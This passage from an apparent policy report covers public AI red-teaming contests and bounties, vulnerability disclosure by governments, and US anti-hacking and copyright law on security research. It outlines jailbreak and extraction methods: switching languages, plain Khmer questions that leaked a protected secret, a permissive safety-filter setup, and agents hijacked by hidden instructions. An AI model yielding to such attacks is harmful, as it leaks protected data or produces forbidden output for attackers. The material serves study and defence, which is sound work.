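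The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because they showed that a known kind of failure could happen, not that it happened systematically. One security engineer was annoyed when the panel rejected his single prompts. The panel then introduced a $50 award for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. People could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day, which annoyed him again. But he learned to gather proper evidence, won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus, and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

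Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single submission. He noticed that the model card did not rule out legal advice, so he asked the model to summarise laws that did not exist. It described a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" and gave a bill number. The panel told him that eight such prompts were promising but asked for 20. He supplied them, and the Allen Institute changed the card to warn that the model may give professional advice by accident and does not replace a qualified professional.

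McGregor and colleagues argue that this change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of the lawyers who filed invented cases in court. That seems optimistic, because the model was no better at law than before and the warning helps only people who read the card. The Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in other documentation, but nobody had shown it to the participants. The winning report therefore partly exposed an inconsistency between two documents. This is a real flaw that a developer can fix quickly, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was.

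The jailbreak results have a similar complication, because the number of successful attacks depended on a setting that participants could not see. While reading reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way. When WildGuard detected something harmful, it prompted OLMo to try again with instructions to refuse, but OLMo did not always refuse. A guaranteed refusal would have stopped some of the attacks. Participants did find jailbreaks that the Allen Institute had not accounted for, and McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of both models to benefit.

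The 2024 challenge produced better evidence than the first but took more work to judge, because the panel had to treat each of 200 reports as a small scientific paper. The panel had legal experts on hand for Shea-Blymyer's invented statutes, but a developer whose model answers questions about medicine or chemistry would also need specialists in those fields. Permission mattered less this time, since anyone could download OLMo and attack it at home, but participants gained a developer who had to answer them in person.

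### The Pentagon's bounties and medical test

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had by then held its own bounty programme for finding bias in AI, run by the software company ConductorAI and Bugcrowd. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reports that it ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024, with $24,000 in prizes. Participants looked for cases where an open-source chatbot's answers favoured or disadvantaged a group protected by federal law, in situations that might plausibly arise in the military. Because the model was open-source, the Pentagon did not need to negotiate with commercial developers the way the DEF CON organisers had.

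The winner, a security researcher named Keith who writes as securingdev, describes two rounds in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings qualified for the second round, where they competed for the money. He submitted 150 findings. He writes that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. When he asked it to choose companies for a contract and told it about their chief executives, it regularly picked those run by men with traditionally English names.

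In one test the model chose the same three people out of five, ten times in a row. Keith correctly says this would almost never happen by chance, but it shows only that the model was consistent. A fair model might also pick the same three every time if they were the best candidates. To demonstrate bias, a tester has to change the candidates' sex or ethnicity, keep everything else the same, and see whether the choice changes. Keith says he eventually worked this way, varying one factor and holding most others constant.

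He found the judging maddening. The reviewers dismissed some findings because the model had hedged, such as by saying women were "likely" to be caretakers in the home. They rejected others without explanation, and some they had already scored became "Not Applicable" after he asked them to correct the priority. As a contestant he had an obvious stake in the scoring, but he did win, and he is sympathetic about the organisers' difficulties with a new kind of contest. His account suggests that the number of accepted findings depended heavily on rules the judges were still working out.

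Nextgov reported that a second bias bounty would follow. A Pentagon announcement reposted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* mentions an exercise with a financial bounty in spring 2024, which may be this second bias bounty.

That announcement was mainly about a test of chatbots for military medicine, which the Pentagon ran with Humane Intelligence. Over 200 people, including doctors and health analysts from the armed forces, compared how three well-known models summarised clinical notes and answered medical questions, using fictional patients. The test drew on likely users rather than an open call to hackers, which makes sense because a clinician is much more likely than a penetration tester to notice that a summary has left out an important symptom.

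The participants reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. In DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025), a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that some of these involved demographics but would not share much more. The Pentagon did not disclose how many were duplicates, how serious they were, or how many answers the participants had examined to find them. It also would not name the models, saying that hiding their identities prevented bias during the evaluation. That justifies hiding the names from testers, but not withholding them after the test. The Pentagon planned to turn the results into benchmarks for judging future suppliers and to write a playbook for other parts of the department. Both would be useful inside the government but would not help an outside hospital choose a model.

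### Contests for AI agents, and Singapore's 2026 challenge

In 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest, in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules. UK AISI was the main sponsor, helped calibrate the automated judging and reviewed every appeal by hand. CAISI, then under its old name, was a co-judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors, so here the developers helped pay for attacks on AI systems. The prizes totalled $171,800.

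Participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and 62,000 succeeded. This 3.4% success rate is not comparable with the 15.5% from DEF CON, because Gray Swan counted attempts, whereas the DEF CON figure counts whole conversations, which averaged more than nine messages each. The tasks and models were different too. A 3.4% rate is also not very reassuring, since an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts at those odds would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. The total number of successes is not a count of separate weaknesses, because one good trick can work thousands of times.

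Singapore held its second government-backed exercise in 2026. A report on the challenge by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes the series as the first multilingual and multicultural red-teaming exercise focused on Asia-Pacific. An earlier summary, IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), reports that participants needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get protected information out of a system in English, while one plain question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, worked immediately. The system apparently did not recognise that different Khmer phrases referred to the same secret. IMDA suggests that the model may have been trained on too little Khmer.

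One comparison cannot show how common the problem is, but it points to a weakness that the 2024 DEF CON challenge was poorly set up to find. Shea-Blymyer won his first bounty there by switching between languages. The organisers then required all submissions to be in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. The rule was understandable with 200 reports to read in two days, but it excluded the people who could most easily have shown where the safeguards were weak.

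### The charge that AI red teaming is "bullshit"

The first main section of the DEF CON 32 almanack is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Cattell, who had helped run both DEF CON challenges, wrote the essay.

Cattell argues that testers can only find a fault if they know what the model is supposed to do, and developers rarely say so clearly. Model cards should fill this gap, but he thinks most of them do not. He also argues that people can use a language model for almost anything and no company can afford to build tests for every use, so a small team at Microsoft, Stanford or NIST will always miss something. Finally, he objects to how the term "red teaming" is used. In traditional security it means looking for unknown problems, but policymakers who demand it for AI usually get evaluations for problems that somebody has already thought of.

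The almanack's editors add that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". They want developers to decide what a system should and should not do, and design it accordingly, before anybody attacks it. Cattell proposes a permanent disclosure programme for AI flaws, modelled on the one for software, in which outsiders could challenge the developer's tests as well as the model. He compares this with medical device regulation, where the law requires only vague "best efforts" before release but sets detailed rules for handling reports of flaws.

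This is much milder than the title. Cattell objects to the belief that a company has made its model safe once it has held a red-teaming exercise, but he does not want hackers to stop. He writes that participants in 2024 produced better tests on security topics than the existing ones, and that hackers who receive bounties "can do an amazing job at this".

Other organisers had already argued for public exercises. In the ITPro Today article, Chowdhury argues that they bring in a more diverse set of people than a typical professional red team. McGregor and colleagues, with Cattell as a co-author, present red teaming as a complement to audits, impact assessments and public consultation, and warn that without effective testing by citizens, developers end up testing AI systems on the public. These arguments do not really conflict with Cattell's, because someone can support public testing of AI models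 and still think a weekend in Las Vegas is a poor way to organise it.

CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) partly supports his point about confused terminology. CSET staff found that most people at the 2024 conference used "AI red teaming" to mean typing prompts into a language model. That usage leaves out attacks on the software around the model, which require different skills and a different test environment. A government that required "red teaming" by law could therefore get only one kind of testing while believing it had both.

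The editors' complaint about great hacks applies more to the public events than to private testing. CAISI gave OpenAI a working attack on one product, ChatGPT Agent, which led to fixes within one business day. The 2023 organisers collected thousands of conversations, many of them about arithmetic, across 21 subjects. The developers may have made good use of these conversations, but nobody outside the companies can check.

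Some of the organisers' aims had little to do with repairs. Lee wrote that the 2023 challenge's backers admitted they cared less about finding serious vulnerabilities than about keeping the public and policymakers talking. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats public participation as a way to teach people how AI systems fail and to learn what concerns their communities. Attendance figures are the right ones to report for these aims. A queue of 2,500 people before the doors opened is decent evidence of interest, and 220 students presumably learned more about how easily a chatbot will agree with them.

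The same figures cannot show that any model became safer. To show that, the organisers would need the developer's permission to test the model again after the developer had repaired it. They would have to repeat the attacks that had succeeded and also try new ones, in case the developer had only taught the model to recognise the old ones. Neither the summary of the 2023 report nor the 2024 paper describes such a retest.

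## What hackers want, and why some keep their distance

Most people who report a flaw want somebody to fix it, but participants in the public AI exercises rarely learned whether anybody had. Repairs to ordinary software can be slow too, and backlogs grew in 2026. *Running With Scissors* (2026), the blog of the disclosure project disclose.io, reported that AI was producing more reports than software maintainers could handle, and that NIST had stopped adding details to 29,000 backlogged entries in its vulnerability database. Even an agency that promises researchers a prompt reply cannot make a two-person software project write patches faster.

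Researchers insist on the right to publish partly to get flaws fixed faster and partly because a talk at DEF CON can make a career. But those who join the closest collaboration agencies offer, testing unreleased models, should expect confidentiality rules. They may therefore lose their best way to press a developer that fails to act.

Money matters more to some researchers than to others. Ellis (2023), in *The Unlikely Romance of Hackers and Government Suitors*, describes hacking for bounties as a viable career, though he founded Bugcrowd, which benefits when agencies run bounties. AI has made bounties harder to sustain, because anyone can now generate and submit plausible nonsense. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bounty in 2026 for this reason, according to *Running With Scissors*. Credit costs an agency much less than a bounty, but independent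 researchers do not control the records. In July 2026 the CVE programme let OpenAI and Anthropic assign official numbers to some of the flaws they find, in a six-month pilot. *Policy Pulse* describes the pilot as closed to everyone else, and a lone researcher must still ask somebody else for a number.

AI researchers also want access to the strongest models. In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as it had with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol ended in July, and UK AISI needed only hours to find "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. Independent hackers might have found some of these earlier if they could have used the model. The government was reasonably worried about who else would get access, but vetting that takes months suits a salaried employee much better than a freelancer.

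Other researchers mainly want to change the rules, and they have had some success. Leonard Bailey, a federal prosecutor, told a Las Vegas conference in August 2026 how years of conversations with hackers led to the Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith research under the CFAA. This is probably the best evidence that talking to officials works. Researchers still want stronger legal protection than a prosecution policy provides. In *EFF at BSidesLV, Black Hat, and DEF CON*, Romero (2026) offered the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to conference-goers with legal concerns.

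### The 2013 break and the later thaw

Some hackers would rather not talk to officials at all, or at least not to intelligence agencies. In 2012 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, gave the keynote speech at DEF CON, and his agency ran a stall with brochures and job applications. The next year Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed how much of people's communications the agency was collecting. On 10 July 2013 DEF CON's founder, Jeff Moss, posted a notice headed "Feds, We Need Some Time Apart", which Krebs on Security (2013) reprinted. Moss wrote that the revelations had made many hackers uncomfortable, and asked federal officials to take a "time-out" and skip that year's conference.

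Moss asked officials who were not speaking not to come and mingle, but he did not ban them. Those who were due to speak stayed on the programme, according to AFP's *US spies not wanted at infamous hacker meet* (2013). The Washington Times (2013) mentioned a second grievance, the prosecution of politically motivated hackers, which many people considered too harsh.

Hackers disagreed about whether keeping officials away was wise. When one reader of the Krebs article asked whether Moss would also give up his seat on a Homeland Security advisory council, another replied that hackers needed him there, because the alternative was someone who would agree with the NSA about everything. A third thought the separation would hurt the NSA's opponents, since officials who mix with outsiders hear other opinions and may find it easier to leak. A handful of comments cannot show what most hackers thought,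 but a hacker who refuses to deal with officials does give up the chance to influence them.

Krebs on Security noted that relations had been hostile before and had improved after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when agencies began to recruit at the conference. They improved again fairly quickly. By 2016 the Pentagon was paying hackers to test its websites, and in 2023 the White House helped bring commercial AI models to DEF CON. Ellis attributes this improvement partly to officials realising that their opponents had almost unlimited skills and resources, and partly to decades of patient explanation by hackers who visited Congress. However, while the agencies that invited hackers in wanted flaws fixed, intelligence agencies also want some left open.

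### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

Suppose NSA staff discover a flaw that lets them take over a popular phone by sending it a specially written message, and the manufacturer does not know about it. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day, because the manufacturer has had no days to fix it. If the agency tells the manufacturer, every owner gets an update, including foreign spies. If it keeps quiet, it can read the spies' phones, but American officials and everyone else with the same model remain exposed.

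The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends on how soon somebody else finds it. If the chance of that is 10% each year, it is 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³). If the yearly chance is 50%, the three-year chance is 88%. AI models that search for flaws presumably raise the odds. *Policy Pulse* cites an Epoch AI chart in which the number of flaws disclosed in July 2026 was five times the record before Claude Mythos Preview. A flaw that was fairly safe to keep ten years ago may not be now. Agencies could respond by disclosing more flaws, or they could collect more because each one would stay useful for less time.

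An agency can also lose control of its tools. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked top-secret NSA attack tools (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017). Other attackers then used stolen American tools on a large scale, in the United States and abroad. The first Trump administration published the rules for deciding which flaws to disclose in November 2017, amid growing concern about these attacks. According to The Washington Times (2017), this was the government's first public explanation of a process that began under President Obama.

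The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) applies to newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. "Equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The policy favours disclosure unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

An agency that learns of a flaw sends it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, and those with an interest have five working days to agree or object. If they can't agree after discussion, a board drawn from several departments decides, by a vote if necessary. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it aims to tell the manufacturer within seven working days. If it keeps the flaw, the agencies reconsider every year. Agreements with outside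 parties can limit what the government discloses, which leaves a significant gap. For example, a company might sell the government a flaw on condition that it never tells the manufacturer.

Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued that the government might need some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). His argument is serious, because an agency that used only published flaws would mostly catch people who neglect their updates, and competent foreign spies install theirs. But the people who bear the risk have no say in the decision to keep a flaw secret and cannot learn afterwards whether it was sensible. In *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), Andi Wilson of New America's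 Open Technology Institute welcomed the new information about what her organisation called a "highly secretive process", which it had long wanted to reform. Outsiders can now read the rules, though they still cannot see how the board applies them to a particular flaw.

Hackers who report to a government office have to trust that office. They can largely avoid this problem by reporting straight to the manufacturer, which can start on a fix whatever the government decides.

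### Germany's plan to pass flaws to its spies

In Germany that office is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which is responsible for defending against cyberattacks. In July 2026 the Interior Ministry published a draft law that would have required the BSI to pass vulnerabilities to the BND, the foreign intelligence service. *Policy Pulse*, drawing on German press reports, explained that the BSI would have had to hand over zero-days without being asked and immediately share what it knew about how a flaw worked.

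According to flyingpenguin's *German Government Pulls Zero-Day Feed Proposal*, a critical blog post, the ministry reasoned that the BND could use a flaw while the manufacturer was still fixing it. The BSI would therefore not necessarily have to delay the repair. On paper the manufacturer would lose nothing, but the BND would gain from every week of delay. eco's *BND Reform* (2026), a statement from the German internet industry's association, objected to the state having any such interest in open flaws. AG Kritis, a group concerned with critical infrastructure, warned that operators would have to ask how far they could still trust the BSI. If researchers and companies stopped reporting to the BSI, the BND would receive nothing from it, and fewer flaws would reach the people who could fix them.

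German hackers already had reasons for suspicion. The netzpolitik.org article *Schwachstellen* reports that the BSI grew out of the BND, answers to the Interior Ministry, and once contributed code to the state's software for spying on suspects' computers. The previous coalition government had promised to close security flaws as quickly as possible, but its Interior Ministry pushed to keep some open for the police, the intelligence services and the armed forces. Dirk Engling, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complained that the BSI was expected both to protect the public and to hoard flaws for its sister agencies.

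The government appears to have dropped the duty. The journalist Florian Flade reported on 10 August that it was out of the bill, and Reuters' *German cabinet approves plan to grant more powers to spy services* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved the wider reform two days later. That day, eco was still criticising the BSI's planned role. It may have been responding to the July draft, or the cabinet's version may have left the BSI some role. Parliament passed the reform in November. ZDFheute's report on the vote, *Bundestag beschließt große Geheimdienstreform*, does not mention the duty, and neither does the Bundestag's account of the bill's first reading, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (2026). These omissions are consistent with Flade's report but do not confirm it.

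The conflict remains even without the duty. The new law lets the BND hack into computers to alter or delete data, for example to sabotage a drone factory. Ministers argued that Germany faced constant attacks, including from Russia, and had relied too heavily on its partners for protection. An agency with these powers will keep looking for ways into other people's computers, and undisclosed flaws are among the best ways in. Removing the duty did not create a statutory process for deciding which flaws to disclose. The Chancellery spent eight years blocking such a process, according to the cybersecurity specialist Sven Herpig, whose account flyingpenguin cites.

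### Private companies and offensive hacking

On 12 August 2026, the day of the German cabinet's decision, President Trump authorised a programme in which vetted American companies break into the computers of foreign criminal groups. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows surveillance operations, in which a company secretly enters a system without the owner's permission to collect information, and effects operations, in which it disrupts, alters or destroys data or equipment. Trump said he did so because the government had made too little use of private companies' skills while foreign gangs defrauded Americans.

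Companies cannot retaliate against attackers on their own. A company must first pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which can demand a bond of at least $1 million and keep it if the company breaks the contract. The company may collect threat information from private clients and public agencies, and then propose an operation. One official from each department reviews every proposal, and the company needs written approval before it acts. The officials cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. If the company discovers it has hit an American target by mistake, it must stop and tell the government.

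Groups that belong to a foreign government are off limits, but officials assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence links it to a government. This speeds up approvals, but a company could attack a foreign state's hackers by mistake.

Individual hackers get little from the programme beyond the chance of a job at one of these companies. *Running With Scissors* pointed out that the programme offered no safe harbour from the CFAA. The companies' operations are supposed to be lawful because they work under the control of federal law enforcement, whose authorised investigations the CFAA already exempts. A researcher who entered the same gang's server on her own to warn its victims would not have that protection. The companies may still face legal risk abroad, since Lawfare notes that they will have to deal with foreign anti-hacking laws.

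The programme could also increase demand for undisclosed flaws, because companies that break into well-defended computers will sometimes want one. The unclassified text contains no rule on whether these companies must tell the manufacturer or submit the flaw to the equities process. Such a rule may exist in the classified annex or in the operating procedures, which were due within 60 days.

### Whether agencies would keep AI flaws

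There seems to be no public example of an agency keeping a flaw in an AI model secret for its own use. CAISI and UK AISI both told OpenAI about the flaws they found in ChatGPT Agent. But an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep some AI flaws secret.

AI agents are the clearest case. If a foreign ministry uses an agent to read its mail, anyone who can hijack the agent with hidden instructions may be able to read the mail too. Reporting the flaw to the developer would protect the agent's other users and probably end the spying, just as with the phone. The 2017 policy covers flaws in "information systems and technologies", which seems broad enough to include flaws in agents.

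Intelligence agencies have less reason to keep a jailbreak secret than a flaw in phone software. An American agency that wants dangerous answers from an American model can ask the developer for a version without safeguards, and it can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing. A jailbreak might still be useful against a foreign company's hosted model, but one that works half the time and may stop working after the next update is less useful than a reliable way into a phone. Disclosing a jailbreak may also achieve less, because the developer may be unable to fix it completely, though it can still watch for the attack and suspend accounts that use it. Spies have no obvious use for a flaw that makes a model give women worse job advice, so there is little reason to keep it secret.

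AI models may cause a bigger problem through the flaws they find in other software. Under the June order, the government gets early access to new models. If the NSA used that access to search for flaws in widely used software, it would have to decide whether to disclose each one. *Running With Scissors* criticised the order for measuring models' ability to find vulnerabilities without explaining how the findings would reach defenders. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse has since given defenders a channel, but that does not settle which flaws an intelligence agency must submit. If a model found a thousand flaws in a month, the equities board would also have far more cases than its members could carefully discuss.

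## How anti-hacking, copyright and contract law reach good-faith testing

Suppose the invoicing company in the earlier example had no vulnerability disclosure policy and had not given the researcher permission to test. She still changes the number in the web address, stops at the first stranger's invoice and tells the company. A federal prosecutor could consider charging her under the CFAA. The company could try to sue her under the same Act and for breaking its terms of service. If she had bypassed a digital lock to find the flaw, copyright law could apply too. She has defences to much of this, but few of them depend on her good intentions.

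### What the CFAA forbids

The CFAA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, lists seven kinds of offence. The one most likely to apply to a researcher covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information from a "protected computer". Protected computers include any used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even those abroad. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the offence now covers information on at least every computer that connects to the internet. The information need not be secret or valuable.

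Other offences depend on damage, which the Act defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A tester who crashes a server has therefore damaged it, even if it restarts an hour later. Someone who deliberately enters a system without authorisation and causes both damage and loss commits an offence even if she was careful. The offence is more serious if she was careless, and more serious still if she intended the damage. Unauthorised access to a non-public government computer can be a crime even if the intruder obtains nothing.

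The Act also punishes extortion, including demands for money backed by a threat to expose information taken without authorisation. A researcher who offers to sell a company her report is probably safe from this charge, but she risks it if she threatens to publish the company's customer records unless it pays, regardless of what she calls the payment.

A first offence of obtaining information normally carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the information was worth more than $5,000, if the offender acted to further another crime or a civil wrong, or if she acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A prosecutor could argue that a hacker hoping for a reward or a consulting contract was seeking financial gain. The maximum is ten years for someone with an earlier conviction. Intentional damage can also carry ten years if it causes one of several listed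 harms, such as $5,000 in losses or interference with a patient's treatment. Judges rarely have reason to sentence a first offender who did no harm to anything near these limits. But they must order anyone they sentence under the Act to forfeit her interest in the equipment she used, which for most researchers is a laptop holding years of work.

Good motives are not a defence. For the basic offence, the prosecutor has to prove intentional access without the right permission, but not that the researcher wanted to hurt anyone. The Act's exemption for law enforcement and intelligence agencies does not cover researchers. Motive still matters for the fraud and extortion offences, which require a dishonest aim, and a judge can consider it at sentencing. It also matters under the Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith research, but a court does not have to acquit someone because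 a prosecutor ignored the policy.

### Employees and researchers who broke the rules

The Act does not define authorisation, which courts generally take to mean permission. It defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". For years, courts disagreed about whether this covered people who were allowed to open a file but did so for a purpose the owner's rules prohibited.

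The leading early case concerned David Nosal, an executive recruiter who had left the search firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded former colleagues to help him start a competitor. According to the law firm Brooks Pierce's *Taking a Walk Back to a Kinder Gentler Interpretation of the Computer*, the colleagues used their own logins to download names and contact details from a confidential database. They had permission to use the database, but company policy forbade them to disclose its contents.

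In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained the difference with an example. An employee who may look only at product information exceeds her access if she opens the customer lists. The government wanted the Act to also cover an employee who may open the customer lists for her job but sends them to a competitor. The judges rejected this by nine votes to two, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *En Banc Ninth Circuit's Nosal Decision Restricts Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's* (2012). They held that the phrase covers restrictions on access to information but not restrictions on its use. Among other things, they worried that company policies are long, change often and go mostly unread, which makes them a poor basis for sending people to prison.

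A jury nevertheless convicted Nosal as an accomplice, because some of his partners had used a current employee's login to get back into the database after leaving Korn/Ferry. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2016. For a researcher, borrowing somebody's password is therefore much more dangerous than breaking a rule about how to use her own.

Four other federal appeals courts had taken the broader view, according to *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Researchers brought the case before anyone had charged them. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether the ranking systems of hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. (Mislove later wrote the White House's account of the 2023 DEF CON challenge.) They planned to create fictitious job seekers, have them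 apply for fictitious jobs, and compare how the sites ranked them. They would label the profiles and jobs as fake to avoid misleading real users, and would pay any access fees. But the sites' terms of service prohibited false information, so the plan would violate them despite these precautions.

Judge John Bates found that the professors faced a credible threat of prosecution, since the Justice Department had never specifically ruled out such a case. The government had argued that they had nothing to fear. Its guidance discouraged such prosecutions, and the head of the department's computer crime section did not expect one. But he also testified that it was not "impossible" for the department to prosecute a similar case in which the harm was trivial.

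The judge then decided that the plan was legal. He reasoned that if breaking a site's terms were a crime, every website owner could write criminal law, and users would have to study each site's small print to stay out of prison. In his view, a person accesses a computer without authorisation only when she gets around an "authentication gate", such as a password check, that establishes whether she has access rights. The professors would not be getting around such a gate, because they would open accounts and log in with their own usernames and passwords.

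The decision is encouraging for people who test websites for bias, but its reach is limited. The same judge had ruled in 2018 that the Act did prohibit the fake accounts, and *Sandvig v. Barr*, a summary by the ACLU of D.C., which represented the professors, acknowledges that the 2020 victory was only one judge's opinion. Bates thought the plan lawful, so he dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. He also left open what happens when a tester gives a site a real company's details to get past its checks, or when a site sends her a letter telling her to stay away. The Ninth Circuit had already held that a person can violate the Act once the owner has explicitly revoked her permission, so continuing to test after such a letter is much riskier than starting.

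### Van Buren and the "gates"

The Supreme Court settled the main disagreement in June 2021, in a case against Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. In an FBI sting, a man offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren ran the search with his own credentials, although his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

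The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, largely because of the word "so" in the phrase "not entitled so to obtain". Six of the nine justices read "so" as referring to the method the definition had just mentioned, which was using a computer that the person is authorised to access. On that reading, Van Buren was entitled to look up licence plates because he was allowed to use that computer to do so, whatever his reason.

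Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion illustrates this with two folders. An employee who may open Folder Y does not violate the Act by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but she does violate it by opening Folder X, which is closed to her. The Supreme Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, because a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. Under the government's reading, the same download would have been legal for a business meeting but criminal for a job application to a competitor. That reading would also have criminalized reading the news at work or embellishing a dating profile.

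This helps researchers who break only rules about purpose. If a site lets customers read its help pages but forbids them to do so "for security research", a customer who reads one for that purpose has not violated the Act under the Court's reasoning. But the same reasoning implies that a good purpose does not excuse a researcher who enters an area closed to her, since Van Buren's purpose was irrelevant to whether his search was a crime.

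In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract or policy can close a gate, or only technology can. For example, a sentence in a website's terms might forbid customers to open the page listing its staff, even though the server shows that page to anyone who types the address. That sentence, which few customers will read, would close the gate only if contracts count.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) found this footnote odd, because most of the opinion seems to require someone to defeat a technological barrier. It mentions a suggestion by Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work both courts cited, that the footnote may have been needed to secure a six-justice majority. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, welcomed the decision as a major victory for a narrow reading, but saw a tension between that footnote and the next, which treats authorisation as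 a matter of authentication. That would give contracts little role in deciding whether access is authorised.

The invoice flaw shows how much uncertainty remains. The researcher could argue that no gate stopped her, since the server sent the invoice without checking whose it was. The company could reply that it gave each customer a login so that they would see only their own invoices. Bates, borrowing from Kerr, thought the key question was whether the owner had limited access according to who the user was, and whether the user had exceeded that limit. On this view the company has a respectable case, even though its server failed to enforce the limit. Missing checks of this kind are among the most common flaws on the web, so the question matters to many people who test websites.

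### Lawsuits under the CFAA

Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue, usually within two years, but only if the violation involves one of five kinds of harm. Four are interference with medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to certain government computers. The fifth is at least $5,000 in losses within a year. A company can reach that threshold even if nothing broke, because "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. A consultant who charges $250 an hour would reach it in 20 hours.

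A defendant can contest these costs. The Supreme Court described the Act's definitions of damage and loss as focused on technological harm, such as corrupted files. A researcher who changed nothing therefore has a reasonable argument that the consultant's bill does not count. A company also cannot easily claim for customers who left after reading about the flaw, because the definition covers lost revenue only if an interruption of service caused it. If the financial loss is the only qualifying harm, the company can recover only economic damages, though it can also ask for a court order against the researcher.

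The Act expressly bars lawsuits over the negligent design of hardware or software, so a customer whose invoice leaked through a careless mistake would have to sue the company under another law.

### Digital locks under Section 1201

Section 1201 dates from 1998 and was aimed at people who copied films and music. It forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* defines circumvention to include bypassing, removing or disabling the measure without the copyright owner's authority. Because software is a copyrighted work, the ban also applies to someone who decrypts the program inside a car or a medical device to look for flaws.

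The CFAA and Section 1201 require permission from different people. A researcher who buys an insulin pump owns that computer and can authorise herself to access it, which largely satisfies the CFAA. But the manufacturer still owns the copyright in the software, and buying the pump does not necessarily give her permission to break the encryption.

Section 1201 has a narrow exception for security testing. It covers access to a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw, with the authorisation of the computer's owner or operator. The researcher can presumably authorise testing of her own pump, but not of a company's server. She also loses the exception if the testing breaks any other applicable law, including the CFAA, so uncertainty about the CFAA's gates test makes her position under copyright law uncertain too. A court must also consider whether she used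 what she learned solely to improve the owner's or operator's security, or shared it directly with the developer. A public talk at DEF CON fits these factors poorly if the manufacturer first learns of the flaw there.

A separate exception for encryption research is more lenient about permission, requiring only a good-faith attempt to get it. However, the court must consider whether the researcher is studying, working or suitably trained in the field, which favours a professor over a self-taught hacker. Section 1201 also restricts making and distributing tools for breaking locks. The security exception allows tools made solely for permitted testing, but a researcher who posts a tool online may struggle to show that this was its only purpose.

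Section 1201 exempts authorised security work by government officials and contractors, but defines this work as finding and fixing vulnerabilities in government computers. A contractor who tests a company's AI model for an agency would therefore need some other permission or exemption.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue without proving a financial loss, and can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted 40 unlocked devices as 40 acts, the damages would be between $8,000 and $100,000. The court may reduce or cancel the award if the researcher had no reason to know she was breaking the law. Prosecutors can act only when someone breaks a lock wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000. Temporary exemptions, which officials reconsider every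 three years, now relax the ban for much ordinary security research.

### Contracts and state laws

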